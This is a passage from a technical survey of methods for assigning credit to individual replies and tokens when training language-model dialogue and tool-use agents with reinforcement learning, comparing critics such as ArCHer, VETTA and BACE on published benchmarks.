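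ILQL penalizes underestimates more than overestimates, which pushes V towards the highest Q among the actions in the data rather than their average Q. Snell and colleagues illustrate why with film reviews. Suppose that positive reviews usually begin "The movie was" and negative ones "The movie wasn't", but the most positive reviews also begin "The movie wasn't". A method that averages over continuations will avoid that opening, while one that values an opening by its best continuation can find the most positive reviews.

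A challenge has the same problem if the counselors in the logs usually followed it up badly. If conversations A and C turned out differently because of the follow-up, the state after the challenge is worth 10, not 5.5, to an agent that follows up well. But if they turned out differently because of the users, no follow-up can guarantee 10, and the critic will overrate challenges. In principle, Q averages over users and only V favors the better replies, but a given reply to a given history seldom appears twice in a log, so there is little data to separate a good reply from a lucky one.

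*Grounded in Reality* (2025), which trains dialogue agents from logs without a value function, describes the further danger that Q-learning will overrate some replies that never appear in the data. The agent will then choose those replies, and bootstrapping will copy the error into earlier states. ILQL reduces this risk by staying close to the logged replies and lowering the values of unlikely tokens.

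*LMRL Gym* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2023) compared ILQL with a critic trained on actual returns. The models were versions of GPT-2, which is very small by current standards. A score of 50 is the training-data average, and 100 is the maximum.

| Task | Imitating the best conversations | Critic trained on returns | ILQL (bootstrapped) | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty Questions | 77.1 | 87.1 | 82.9 | 72.9 |
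| Guess My City | 48.0 | 88.0 | 75.0 | 49.9 |
| Car Dealer (negotiation) | 54.8 | 57.2 | 46.3 | 50.5 |
| Text maze | 68.9 | 75.0 | 99.9 | 79.7 |

Bootstrapping clearly outperformed training the critic on returns in the maze, but the critic trained on returns did best of the four methods on all three dialogue tasks. These results count against bootstrapping in dialogue, but not against using a critic. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that full temporal-difference learning may be harder to scale to complex text.

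### What the critic should know about the user

A learned value function usually takes the full text of the conversation as input. This text contains all the information the agent has, but it also allows shortcuts. *CaPtain* (2026) shows one such shortcut in robots that a language model controls by writing code. Before the robot had grasped anything, adding counts of its past actions to the input made the value function better at predicting which attempts would succeed. Its score rose from 0.773 to 0.862, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the counts mostly reflected how much time had passed, and the value function began assigning blame to steps in which the robot was only looking.

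More accurate prediction had made credit assignment worse. A dialogue critic could fail in the same way. In RLVER, a conversation ends early if the user reaches their emotional goal, so a high turn number suggests that the conversation is going badly. A critic that relies on turn number will assign negative credit to each question for using up a turn.

The researchers corrected this by giving the critic only the physical state of the scene and comparing values at a fixed time. Looking then received just 1.3% of the total credit and blame. But this critic can't register what the robot learned by looking. Similarly, a critic that receives only the user's mood can't credit a question that leaves the mood unchanged but tells the agent what is wrong, so a compact state for dialogue has to include what the agent has found out.

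*Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (2026) does this for tutoring. Its state is an estimate of what the student knows. PPO trains a policy to choose the next topic, and a language model conducts the conversation about it. Training takes little compute because it uses simulated right and wrong answers and no language model. For the same reason, the method can learn which topic to raise but not which question to ask about it.

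*DeepSAGE* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for counseling. It divides a first session of cognitive behavioral therapy into eleven stages. The state consists of the current stage, the number of turns spent in it and a numerical summary of the last four messages. A policy trained with PPO chooses one of seven intentions, such as offering support or identifying unhelpful thoughts, and GPT-4o-mini writes the reply. The reward combines relevance with how much clients disclose about themselves, minus a small penalty for long stages.

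The researchers tested the learned policy on 100 simulated sessions, with GPT-4o-mini also playing the clients. The policy scored 0.85 for completing the stages with anxious clients and 0.84 with depressed ones, while a version that chose intentions at random scored 0.77 with both. The learned policy also used slightly fewer messages. This is reasonable evidence that it learned something useful about when to use each intention.

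Learning contributed much less to the gains in engagement. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average length of depressed clients' messages was 0.35 when the counselor model was given only the stage, 0.62 with random intentions and 0.63 with learned ones. Nearly all of the increase came from giving the model an explicit intention, even a random one. Model-estimated distress also fell further with the learned policy, but no comparison of distress among depressed clients was statistically significant.

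The reward measures disclosure by counting first-person pronouns and mentions of things like family and work, so it favors getting clients to talk. Experts who reviewed 18 of the conversations found most realistic but said some relied too heavily on questions. The seven intentions don't include holding a boundary, which the researchers plan to add.

*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) keeps the full dialogue history but changes what the critic predicts. In a mental-health setting, its value model predicts user behavior over several horizons, such as what the user does in the next few messages or whether they return within a set number of days. The shorter horizons provide feedback long before the final outcome. But a user may come back because the agent helped or because it was pleasant to talk to, and a reply that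 challenges the user could score badly because it is less pleasant.

### A critic that gets the answer in advance

In a simulator, the critic can receive information that the agent doesn't. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with an agent that writes Python functions. The agent starts with a vague description and has ten rounds to ask questions and submit its code. A simulated user answers from a reference solution, and the agent succeeds if its code passes ten hidden tests. The critic receives the reference solution along with the conversation.

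SWEET-RL's critic estimates advantages directly, without predicting values. The critic is a language model. To score a reply, it takes each token's log-probability under the critic, subtracts the token's log-probability under a frozen copy of the original model, and averages the differences. Training uses pairs of stored conversations about the same task and teaches the critic to give the better conversation a higher total score. The critic then ranks 16 candidate replies at each turn, and DPO trains the agent to prefer replies from the top half.

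| Training method (Llama-3.1-8B) | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 22.4% |
| Imitating successful conversations | 28.2% |
| DPO on whole conversations, no critic | 34.4% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% |
| SWEET-RL without the reference solution | 31.2% |
| SWEET-RL with a numerical output instead of log-probabilities | 36.2% |

Without the reference solution, using the critic was worse than using no critic. The critic also needed plenty of data, and with only 3,000 training conversations, plain DPO did better. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues trained an ordinary value function on the same privileged information. It was worse than SWEET-RL's critic at picking the best of several candidate replies, and they attribute this to poor generalization to new tasks.

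Emotional support has no reference solution, but a critic could receive the simulated user's hidden intentions and mood. Suppose a challenge turns out like A or like C depending on whether the user is ready, which the agent can't see, and comfort is worth 2.5 either way. A critic that knows whether the user is ready would give the challenge +2.75 with ready users and −1.75 with the others, so it would no longer credit or blame the second reply for which kind of user the agent happened to get. The agent can't tell the users apart, so it learns from the average, which is again +0.5.

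The critic's input must include the conversation as well as the hidden facts, because the correct code alone doesn't show whether the agent has asked enough questions to write it.

### Credit from log-probabilities

SWEET-RL's training data determine only the total score of each conversation. How that total is divided among the replies depends on how the critic generalizes from other conversations. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same principle in a method called ITPO, but updates the scoring model throughout training and gives it no hidden information. ITPO therefore has no value function, but it still trains a second model.

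ITPO adds up the log-probability ratios of the tokens in each reply. In the normalized version, a softmax turns these sums into shares that add up to 1, and each reply's reward is its share of the outcome reward. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on three kinds of dialogue with a simulated user. The table compares ordinary outcome rewards with learned shares (in italics) for three ways of computing advantages. The measures are accuracy for tutoring, overlap with a target text for writing and a diagnosis score for consultations.

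| Task | PPO with a critic | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math tutoring | 26.8, *27.2* | 29.1, *32.5* | 26.4, *31.1* |
| Document writing | 40.6, *45.2* | 37.4, *44.8* | 39.3, *42.8* |
| Medical consultation | 58.4, *62.4* | 65.1, *69.2* | 66.4, *71.7* |

Dividing the outcome among the replies by learned shares helped in all nine comparisons. Random shares did about as well as giving every reply the full outcome, so the benefit came from how the shares were learned. In one tutoring conversation, the model soon gave the largest share to the first reply, which had cleared up an ambiguity.

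Three experts also marked the best and worst reply in each of 32 conversations. The normalized method matched 48 of the 64 labels, compared with 16 expected by chance. But the experts judged the quality of the replies, which may differ from their later effects. The method also can't distinguish between replies when a conversation's outcome reward is zero, because every reply's share is then zero and a good question gets no more credit than the mistakes that followed.

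Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, train no second model. They work with search agents, not dialogue, and use questions with known answers. After each search or page visit, a frozen copy of the original model computes the average log-probability of the correct answer, given everything found so far. The distance of this number from zero is the remaining gap, and the credit for a step is:

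credit = log(gap before / gap after)

Apart from a small correction, halving the gap always earns a reward of 0.69, while narrowing it from 5.1 to 5.0 earns only 0.02. These rewards are TD errors computed from the frozen model's values. Like MICA's rewards, they add up to the total progress, so redundant searches can't inflate the score.

A search sometimes only lists the page that later supplies the evidence, so Tao and colleagues also pass credit back over a few steps. With this method, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 35.6 on a search benchmark, compared with 30.0 with GRPO. Passing credit back too far lowered the score to 28.9. Each score comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

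The method could work for the customer who wants a particular jacket, because the agent's questions can make the correct answer more probable. A support conversation has no such answer. A simulated user's hidden intention might serve as one, but an agent can work out what someone wants and still not help them.

### Do errors build up over a long conversation?

When a critic is trained by bootstrapping, its errors accumulate as conversations get longer, because each prediction inherits the errors of the next. If every step adds an underestimate of 0.1, a prediction ten turns from the end can be off by 1. A critic trained on actual returns avoids this accumulation, but its targets are noisier.

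Without discounting, the error in a single reply's GAE score is a weighted average of the critic's errors in later states minus its error in the current one, so it doesn't grow with conversation length in the same way. But a longer conversation contains more replies with wrong scores. *Drowning in Routine* (2026) analyzes when this matters. If one reply in twenty decides the outcome, an exact critic gives the other nineteen a score of zero, while a flawed one gives each of them a small random score. The rarer the decisive replies, the more accurate the critic has to be to improve on a shared score. The proof assumes that the errors average out, so a critic that consistently undervalues conversations with upset users would do worse than the proof implies.

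The evidence from dialogue is mixed. In ITPO's experiments with ordinary outcome rewards, PPO with a critic scored well below the two other methods in medical consultations, above both in document writing and between them in tutoring. Wang and colleagues conclude that the critic didn't help, and GRPO beats PPO on all three tasks once they subtract a penalty for length. But with the learned shares as rewards, PPO had the best document-writing score of any method. The critic may have struggled mainly because a single reward at the end gave it too little to learn from.

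Removing the critic doesn't solve the problem, because GRPO uses the same baseline throughout a conversation. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) found that, for search agents, the gap between this fixed baseline and the true value of the current state can grow large as the number of turns rises. In extreme cases, the baseline can add more noise than it removes.

A critic's errors can be measured. Zhang treats its scores as predictions that need checking against real continuations, and *FOCUS* (2026) does this for language-model agents, using the average result of 16 continuations as the reference. Its critic ranked states more accurately as training went on. For dialogue, an overall figure could hide the error that matters most. If one state in twenty follows a challenge and the critic underrates only those states, by 2 points each, its average error is just 0.1, but the 2-point error is four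 times what is needed to turn a good challenge's one-step score negative.

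## How do two-level methods divide credit between replies and words?

A critic can score whole replies or individual tokens, and each choice has a drawback. In a conversation with ten replies of 200 tokens each, a token-level critic predicts values at 2,000 steps, and with bootstrapping, a reward at the end spreads back through them gradually. When Zhou and colleagues tested ArCHer, token-level ILQL took more than ten days to converge on one task, while imitating the best conversations took less than a day. A reply-level critic predicts values at only ten steps, but it gives every token in a reply the same score. If the agent makes a pointless apology and then asks the right question, a high score for the reply makes both more likely.

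Two-level methods use a reply-level critic to judge the reply and a token-level policy to write it. Some also estimate which tokens mattered.

### What token-level credit can add

Giving every token the reply's advantage is noisy but correct on average, much like giving every reply the conversation's score. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hybrid Advantage Estimation with Unified Critic for VLM Agentic Reinforcement Learning* that exact reply-level and token-level advantages produce the same expected update if the two discounts match. Token-level credit can therefore reduce noise, but it can't correct a wrong estimate of the reply's advantage.

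In the invented support conversation, the start is worth 3 and opening with a challenge is worth 3.5. Suppose the challenge is "But she rang twice", each word is one token, and the model always continues with a challenge after writing "But". The value rises from 3 to 3.5 at the first word and then stays there, so "But" has an advantage of +0.5 and the other three words have 0. Reply-level credit gives all four words +0.5.

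### ArCHer

ArCHer, from 2024, trains its critic on stored conversations. For each stored turn, s is the conversation so far, a is the reply, r is the reward and s′ is the conversation after the user's answer. The critic has two parts, Q and V, each with its own loss:

Q loss = average of [Q(s, a) − r − γ · V_copy(s′)]²

V loss = average of [V(s) − Q_copy(s, a_new)]²

The first is temporal-difference learning on whole replies. In the second, a_new is a new reply that the current model writes at the same point, so V learns the average value of the current model's replies. The copies are delayed versions of the two networks, and each update moves them only slightly towards the current ones. Without this delay, Q and V would each be trained towards a target that shifts at every step. ArCHer also trains two versions of each network and uses the lower estimate, because bootstrapped critics tend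 to overestimate the value of actions.

This critic is *off-policy*, meaning it can learn from conversations with older versions of the model. This works because the user's answer depends on what the agent wrote, regardless of which version wrote it, and V estimates the current model's expected return from that point. PPO, by contrast, discards its conversations after each round.

The policy then learns from the critic. It writes a new reply at a stored point, and the critic scores that reply without any user having to answer it:

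policy loss = −average of A(s, a_new) · Σ log π(token i | s, earlier tokens)

where A(s, a_new) = Q(s, a_new) − V(s)

The basic version of ArCHer uses REINFORCE, with the critic's advantage as the reward for the reply. Although it trains at two levels, it assigns credit only to whole replies, so every word of the challenge in the example gets +0.5.

The second level comes from an optional network that predicts the reply's advantage from the tokens written so far. At each token, the algorithm subtracts this prediction from the reply's advantage. The prediction is 0 before "But" and 0.5 after it, so the four words get +0.5, 0, 0 and 0, which are their true advantages.

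Zhou and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to put the main critic at the reply level. Their worst-case bound on the error of the estimated advantages is γ√L times as large for a token-level critic as for a reply-level one, where L is the maximum number of tokens in a reply. With γ = 0.95 and replies of up to 64 tokens, the bound is 7.6 times as large. These are upper bounds, so the difference in practice may be much smaller.

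#### How ArCHer performed

The tests used GPT-2 as the agent. Two of the tasks were dialogue games with a simulated partner. In Twenty Questions, the agent has to identify a hidden word from 157 possibilities by asking yes-or-no questions, and an easier version has ten possible words. In Guess My City, the agent has to identify one of 100 cities, and it can ask any question and get a free-form answer. The other two tasks were a text-based detective game and WebShop, the simulated online shop. None of the four tasks involved a real person or a user whose feelings could change.

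Zhou and colleagues compared ArCHer with token-level PPO, with imitation of the best tenth of recent attempts, and with CHAI, which uses a reply-level critic to pick the best of five candidates from a frozen model. ArCHer ended with the best results on every task except the detective game, where it matched the best alternative. CHAI improved faster at first but levelled off, probably because choosing among a frozen model's replies leaves little room to improve.

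ArCHer's headline result is that it needed about 100 times less data than PPO in Twenty Questions, where the agent loses a point for each turn without a correct guess and the worst score is −20. ArCHer passed −17 with fewer than 1,000 samples, while PPO needed more than 100,000. But −17 is a low score, since plain imitation of stored games scored −16.8 in a separate experiment. Much of the saving must also come from reusing old conversations, which PPO can't do, so the 100-fold figure doesn't measure the benefit of two levels.

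One experiment isolates token-level credit. On Guess My City, adding the extra network improved ArCHer by a large margin. Zhou and colleagues chose that game because its replies are longer and more varied than in the other tasks, so sharing one score among all the tokens should be noisiest there. They add that the extra computation may not be worthwhile for short replies. ArCHer still needed thousands of conversations, too many to collect from live users. The next section covers a later test on clarification dialogues, along with other evidence on questions.

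### GLIDER and learning without new conversations

ArCHer's policy loss fails when training uses only stored conversations, because the policy drifts towards unseen replies whose value the critic overestimates. In Zhou and colleagues' offline version of Twenty Questions, a policy trained with this loss ended with a score of −20. Imitating the stored replies in proportion to their advantage scored −14.1, while imitating only the best games scored −15.4.

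GLIDER, which Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Conquer*, introduced for simulated household tasks and science experiments, works this way. Its critic learns Q and V for whole sentences, with the same Q loss as ArCHer and a V loss that leans towards the better actions, as in ILQL. The policy loss is:

policy loss = −average of exp(A(s, a)/β) · Σ log π(token i | s, earlier tokens)

The number β controls how strongly the advantage affects a stored reply's weight. With β = 1, a reply with an advantage of +0.5 gets a weight of 1.65 and one with −0.5 gets 0.61, so the policy still imitates the worse reply, but less strongly. All the tokens in a reply share one weight, so GLIDER's critic doesn't identify which words mattered either.

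GLIDER's two levels are a planner that sets a subtask and a controller that carries it out over several actions. This resembles counselling systems that separate choosing a strategy from writing the reply. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the planner lowered the score on unseen science tasks from 68.3 to 53.9. This is good evidence for planning in subtasks, but the comparison doesn't test ways of dividing a reply's credit among its tokens.

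The mix of training data mattered even more. Hu and colleagues got a score of 29.7 when training on expert demonstrations alone, 36.0 on mediocre attempts alone, and 68.3 on a mix of one part expert to two parts mediocre. This suggests that logs of skilled counsellors may be poor training data for a dialogue critic if nobody in them handles a challenge badly.

### VETTA

VETTA (Chen, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) estimates credit for both replies and tokens during ordinary PPO training. Its critic is one small network with two numerical outputs, or *heads*. The reply head predicts the return once per reply, just before the agent starts writing, while the token head predicts it before every token.

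The algorithm then runs generalized advantage estimation twice, once from reply to reply with γ and λ at 0.95, and once from token to token with both at 1. The token pass skips text returned by the environment and places each turn's reward on the last token of the reply. Each head is trained on the returns at its own level.

The credit for token j is:

A_reply + α · (A_token j − mean token advantage in this reply)

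The bracketed term averages zero over the reply, so the reply's average credit stays at A_reply. The number α sets how much credit can differ between tokens. The table shows the token credits for the challenge, with α = 1 and an exact reply advantage of +0.5. The conversation returns 8 if the challenge works and −1 if it fails.

| Token | Value before it | Token advantage if it works | Token advantage if it fails | Centred, either way | VETTA credit |
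|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| But | 3.0 | +5.0 | −4.0 | +0.375 | +0.875 |
| she | 3.5 | +4.5 | −4.5 | −0.125 | +0.375 |
| rang | 3.5 | +4.5 | −4.5 | −0.125 | +0.375 |
| twice | 3.5 | +4.5 | −4.5 | −0.125 | +0.375 |

Centring removes the noise from how the conversation happened to end, because that noise shifts all four token advantages equally. The centred advantages depend only on the critic's predictions within the reply. Simply adding the two kinds of advantage would bring the noise back, giving the first word +5.5 in one conversation and −3.5 in the other.

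The average credit stays the same, but the update changes. "But" gets +0.875 although its true advantage is +0.5. A comforting opening word would have got −0.875 instead of −0.5. With exact predictions and replies of equal length, VETTA multiplies the average push on token j of L by 1 + α(L − j)/L. At α = 3, this makes the push on the first tokens of a long reply almost four times as strong and leaves the push on the last token unchanged. So α also controls how strongly training acts on the way a reply begins. Chen and colleagues caution that token credits that add up to zero can still change the model, and that a token's credit doesn't measure what would happen if another token replaced it.

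In one published example from a household task, the agent picks up a book. The reply had an advantage of 2.348. Within that reply, "take" gained 0.180 and "from" lost 0.695, but both words still ended up with positive credit. It is hard to see why "from" was the weaker choice.

#### Results and computing cost

VETTA's four benchmarks are ALFWorld's household tasks, WebShop, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and ScienceWorld's simulated experiments. None of them is a dialogue task. The table gives success rates in percent.

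| Task and model size | GRPO | Best other method | VETTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5B | 72.8 | 86.1 (GiGPO) | 91.9 |
| ALFWorld, 7B | 77.6 | 94.3 (Turn-PPO) | 95.5 |
| WebShop, 1.5B | 56.8 | 67.4 (GiGPO) | 73.8 |
| WebShop, 7B | 66.1 | 75.2 (GiGPO) | 76.0 |
| Sokoban, reward for success only, 3B | 28.7 | 78.1 (Turn-PPO) | 84.9 |
| Sokoban, rewards along the way, 3B | 60.9 | 78.7 (Turn-PPO) | 80.7 |
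| ScienceWorld, 7B | 38.1 | 50.7 (Turn-PPO) | 52.2 |

VETTA comes first in every row, but its lead over the next-best method is about one point with the 7-billion-parameter model and around six with the smaller one. The researchers trained each VETTA model once. Any spread they report comes from running the same trained model three times, so it doesn't show how much results would vary between training runs.

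The clearest practical gain is a faster critic. VETTA's critic keeps only the first two of the original model's 28 layers (Transformer blocks). On ALFWorld, this cut the critic's time per training step from 152 seconds to 20, and its share of the whole step from about 26% to 4%. On WebShop, it cut the time from 92 seconds to 8. Success rates were also higher than with the full critic. Using a separate two-layer critic for each level lowered success rates compared with sharing one, from 93.6% to 89.3% on ALFWorld and from 72.8% to 58.4% on WebShop.

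Two blocks may not be enough for dialogue, though. In a household simulator, the critic can read directly whether the agent is holding the book, but in emotional support it has to infer the user's state from ambiguous messages.

### Bi-level GAE

*Bi-level GAE* connects the two levels differently. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VAGEN*, developed it for agents that see images. The algorithm computes an advantage for each reply, assigns it to the reply's last token and then works backwards through the reply:

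A_i = γ · V(after token i) − V(before token i) + γλ · A_(i+1)

The full version also includes a small penalty at each token for diverging from a reference model. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) uses the same scheme for visual agents.

The reply advantage here is measured from the end of one reply to the end of the next. By the end of the challenge in the example, the value has already risen to 3.5, so the reply advantage averages zero. With γ and λ at 1 within the reply, the backward pass gives "But" +0.5 and the other words 0 on average. These are the exact token advantages, without the extra amount that VETTA adds to the opening word.

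But credit for choosing to challenge rather than comfort now comes entirely from the token-level predictions. If the critic's prediction doesn't change at "But", or changes at the wrong word, the reply-level pass corrects the error only indirectly. VETTA's reply head makes its prediction before the agent starts writing, so its reply advantage includes credit for that choice.

Wang and colleagues found that bi-level GAE alone gave significant but inconsistent gains and could make training unstable when intermediate rewards were sparse or inaccurate. Their full method raised average performance from 0.76 to 0.82, but on most tasks it also rewarded the model for describing the scene correctly. In the one exception, reproducing images in code, they added only bi-level GAE, and the score rose from 0.78 to 0.79.

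### Does token-level credit help?

Testing what token-level credit adds requires keeping the reply-level credit and removing only the differences between tokens. *How Much, Then Where* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this most cleanly, with a method called FACTOR. A critic first sets the credit for each action. A copy of the model then recomputes the probability of each token with the environment's response included in its input. When the action's credit is positive, tokens that became more probable get larger weights. The weights are never negative and average one, so they can't change the action's total credit or reverse the sign of any token's credit.

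The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, from adding token-level credit to turn-level credit.

| Method | Task | Change |
|---|---|---|
| FACTOR | ALFWorld | −0.2 |
| FACTOR | WebShop | +1.6 |
| FACTOR | ScienceWorld | +2.1 |
| VETTA | WebShop | +4.8 or +13.0 |
| HyGAE | Sokoban | +45 |
| HyGAE | FrozenLake (crossing a grid) | +10 |
| HyGAE | Robot-arm tasks | +75 |

VETTA has two estimates of the gain from token-level credit because the full method can be compared with two reply-only versions. Success was 72.8% with both kinds of credit. When the policy used only reply credit, success was 59.8% if the critic still trained both heads and 68.0% if it trained only the reply head. A developer without token-level credit would train only the reply head, so 4.8 points is the fairer estimate. With 500 test tasks, each success rate has a standard error of about two points,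 so even that gain is uncertain.

VETTA's performance also depends on α. On WebShop, it reached 73.8% with α = 3 but only 59.7% with α = 1, which is no better than either version without token credit. On ALFWorld, α = 1 did better, reaching 91.9% compared with 79.8% for α = 3. A developer would have to tune α for each new task, and a poor choice could lower performance by more than token-level credit improves it.

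Zhang and colleagues built HyGAE on their proof about the two levels. It takes a weighted average of the reply and token advantages, and its gains look very large. But the weight also changes what the critic learns to predict, so the version with only reply credit may have failed because of a bad critic. That version's success rate on Sokoban was 38%, against 59% with only token credit. Chen and colleagues started from the same 3-billion-parameter model and found the opposite order, with 78% for reply credit and 35% for token credit. The two set-ups differ in other ways, but a reversal this large suggests that the details of the critic matter more than the level at which it works.

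*ERA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also provides evidence against token-level credit. The researchers trained agents for household and robot-arm tasks with token-level, bi-level and reply-level GAE, keeping all other settings identical. Reply-level GAE did best on both. Compared with token-level GAE, it raised success on unseen tasks from 48% to 60% for household tasks and from 35.4% to 43.8% for robot-arm tasks. Bi-level GAE was only modestly better than token-level GAE, which the researchers attribute to its reliance on unstable token-level predictions. This fits the weakness in the example above.

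Getting the reply's credit right seems to matter more than dividing it among the tokens. In FACTOR, replacing the separate credit for each action with one shared score lowered performance by 2.1, 1.9 and 3.5 points on the three tasks, a larger drop than removing the token shares caused on any of them. Token-level credit is a possible refinement once the reply-level critic works.

As with CTC-GRPO, a loss that counts every token equally gives long replies more weight. In an example from Ma and colleagues, a six-token action with a credit of 0.6 contributes 3.6 to the training objective, while a three-token action with a credit of 1.0 contributes only 3. They first average over the tokens in each action, so an action's length no longer changes its weight. The same correction would suit support dialogues.

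Apart from ArCHer's result on Guess My City, all of this evidence on token-level credit comes from tool-use, game or robot tasks, where a single wrong token, such as the name of the wrong shelf, can make an action fail. Support replies rarely depend on one token in this way. Whether "That doesn't sound like hatred to me" comforts or hurts someone depends on the whole sentence and on what came before it, so there may be less token-level signal for a critic to learn.

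## Which methods reward a question whose benefit comes later?

A clarifying question takes up a turn now, and its benefit comes in a later reply. Khebour and Krishnaswamy's shopping task is a good test of whether training can teach that trade-off, because they know how many questions each conversation needs. They also used the same starting model and training conversations for GRPO, ArCHer and a new critic called BACE.

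### A task with a known number of questions

The conversations come from SIMMC 2.1, a set of shopping dialogues. The agent sees the dialogue so far and a list of the objects the customer could mean, with each one's brand, price, rating, sizes and position in the shop. It can't see colours or patterns. At each turn, it either names an object, which ends the conversation, or asks about one attribute. It can ask at most three questions. Each answer rules out some objects, but the list stays the same, so the agent has to work out from the transcript which ones remain.

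Khebour and Krishnaswamy find the right number of questions using an *oracle*, a program that knows which object the customer wants. It keeps asking about whichever attribute best splits the remaining objects until only one is left. Of the 2,483 test conversations, 1,701 need no question, 550 need one, 184 need two and 48 need three or more. The last group includes 12 that the available questions can't resolve.

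When a request is clear, the list contains just one object, so the agent can tell from the list's length whether to ask. Deciding when to stop asking is harder, and only conversations that need at least two questions test it. The reward is −0.1 for each question, +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one, so asking is better than guessing until the agent is 95% sure.

Without training, the underlying 7-billion-parameter model asked a question in 52% of the conversations that needed none and failed to ask in 74% of those that needed one. Most of its questions were offers of further help, such as adding an item to the cart. The model's average reward was 0.486, compared with 0.584 for a version that never asked.

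### Three methods from one starting point

All three methods start from a model that imitates the oracle. Khebour and Krishnaswamy trained it on 29,635 conversations, and they made more than half of these by changing the candidates and the target in real conversations. Each method then makes one pass through about 11,000 real conversations, in five separate runs.

GRPO runs each conversation four times to form its groups. ArCHer uses its usual reply-level critic, but in this version the critic also determines whether the agent asks or answers.

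BACE, short for Belief-Aware Critic with Epistemic tracking, freezes the imitation model and uses it only as a writer. At each turn, the writer drafts a question and an answer, and a critic picks the one with the higher predicted value. The critic learns from the average of two targets:

target for Q = ½ · [r + V_copy(next state)] + ½ · G

Here r is the immediate reward, V_copy is a delayed copy of the critic's prediction and G is the return that followed. The half based on G matters most early in training. Suppose two jackets are left and the critic still predicts 0 for every state. On its own, the half based on r and V_copy would give the question a value of −0.1, below the average of 0 for guessing. The actual return is 0.9, so the combined target is 0.4, which favours asking.

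BACE also starts training its critic with replay. The program returns to each state in 150 conversations and plays it out twice with an answer and twice with a question. The critic learns both results and the difference between them. But the question branch always answers after one question, so this stage undervalues questions that need a follow-up, and later training has to correct that.

### What happened when one question wasn't enough

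The first three columns give the share of conversations in which the agent asked the right number of questions and then named the right object. The ± figures are standard deviations across the five runs.

| Method | One question needed | Two needed | Three or more needed | Average reward overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.976 | 0.859 | 0.479 | 0.938 |
| GRPO | 0.990 | 0.660 ± 0.324 | 0.250 ± 0.074 | 0.926 ± 0.025 |
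| ArCHer | 0.983 | 0.623 ± 0.148 | 0.200 ± 0.111 | 0.918 ± 0.011 |
| BACE | 0.978 | 0.853 ± 0.000 | 0.562 ± 0.000 | 0.940 ± 0.000 |

GRPO and ArCHer became slightly better than the imitation model when one question was enough and much worse when it wasn't. Their usual mistake was to answer one question too early. In one conversation with eight candidates, a question about the brand narrowed them to five identical jackets, and a question about whether the target was on the left or the right narrowed them to two. The imitation model and BACE then asked whether it was at the top or the bottom and answered correctly, while GRPO and ArCHer guessed wrong.

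GRPO's average is misleading because one of its five runs stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 training conversations and finished with a reward of 0.881. The other four averaged about 0.937, almost the same as the starting model. When three or more questions were needed, though, the mean and spread imply that every GRPO and ArCHer run did worse than imitation.

The results on a separate set of 960 development conversations are harder to interpret because the published averages imply that one GRPO run never asked a question, but every run in the main test asked whenever the request was ambiguous.

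GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which may have contributed to the early answers. Suppose two jackets are left after the first question. Three of the four rollouts ask again and score 0.8, while the fourth guesses and scores 0.9 if it is right or −1.1 if it is wrong. A wrong guess scores 1.9 points less than asking again, and a right guess scores only 0.1 more. But when one rollout differs from three equal ones, the division makes its advantage −1.73 or +1.73, however large the difference is. Both outcomes are equally likely, so the guess's advantage averages zero and training in such groups doesn't discourage it. Without the division, its advantage would average −0.68.

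Conversations that need more than one question are also rare in the training data. Only 840 of the real conversations need two questions and 162 need exactly three, so a model that learns to ask once and then answer will do well in almost every conversation.

The imitation model's lead over GRPO and ArCHer is less surprising given that it learned from an oracle that knew the right object, whereas they had only the rewards. Its score was also close to the maximum, since perfect play would average about 0.957. The experiment therefore mostly tests whether a method preserves good questioning habits rather than whether it can discover them.

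The three methods also made very different numbers of updates. GRPO made 38 to 66 per run, probably because the starting model was so consistent that all four scores in most groups were equal. ArCHer made 5,654 and was still improving at the end. BACE made about 28,000 and used roughly five times as much computing time as GRPO.

### How much of BACE's lead is credit assignment?

BACE gives its critic information that the other two methods must infer. A program applies the task's rules to each answer and keeps a list of the objects still possible, which goes into the prompt. The critic also gets numbers derived from the list, such as how many objects remain and how likely a random guess is to be right. After training, more than 99% of BACE's decisions followed one rule: ask while more than one object remains. This rule is easy to learn when the number of remaining objects is an input.

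Khebour and Krishnaswamy checked which inputs one trained critic relied on at 690 points where it could still ask a question. Removing the written list changed none of its decisions. Recalculating the numbers as if no object had been ruled out changed 220 decisions, nearly all in states where only one object was left and the critic should have answered.

In shorter training runs, leaving out the written list lowered BACE's success on the longest conversations from 0.514 to 0.361, though results varied widely between runs. Even without the list, BACE outperformed GRPO and ArCHer. But the researchers never trained BACE without the numbers, and never gave GRPO or ArCHer the list or the numbers.

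The frozen writer seems less important. The average question removed 1.50 bits of uncertainty with BACE, 1.57 with ArCHer and 1.59 with GRPO (one bit halves the possibilities). Agents trained with ArCHer and GRPO asked questions about as informative as BACE's but stopped too soon.

A version with a weaker writer, which had imitated the oracle only on real conversations, gives better evidence that BACE learned from its rewards. This writer earned a reward of 0.908 on its own and 0.945 when a BACE critic, after 2,000 training conversations, chose between its questions and answers. Outcome rewards can evidently teach a critic when to stop asking questions if it knows how many objects remain.

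BACE's lead over the imitation model is much smaller. On the longest conversations, BACE succeeds 27 times out of 48 and the imitation model 23, and when two questions are needed, BACE is slightly behind. The comparison is a good reason to give a critic an explicit record of what the agent has found out, but it doesn't show that BACE's mixed target assigns credit better than ArCHer's one-step target or GRPO's shared score.

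### Rewarding the information itself

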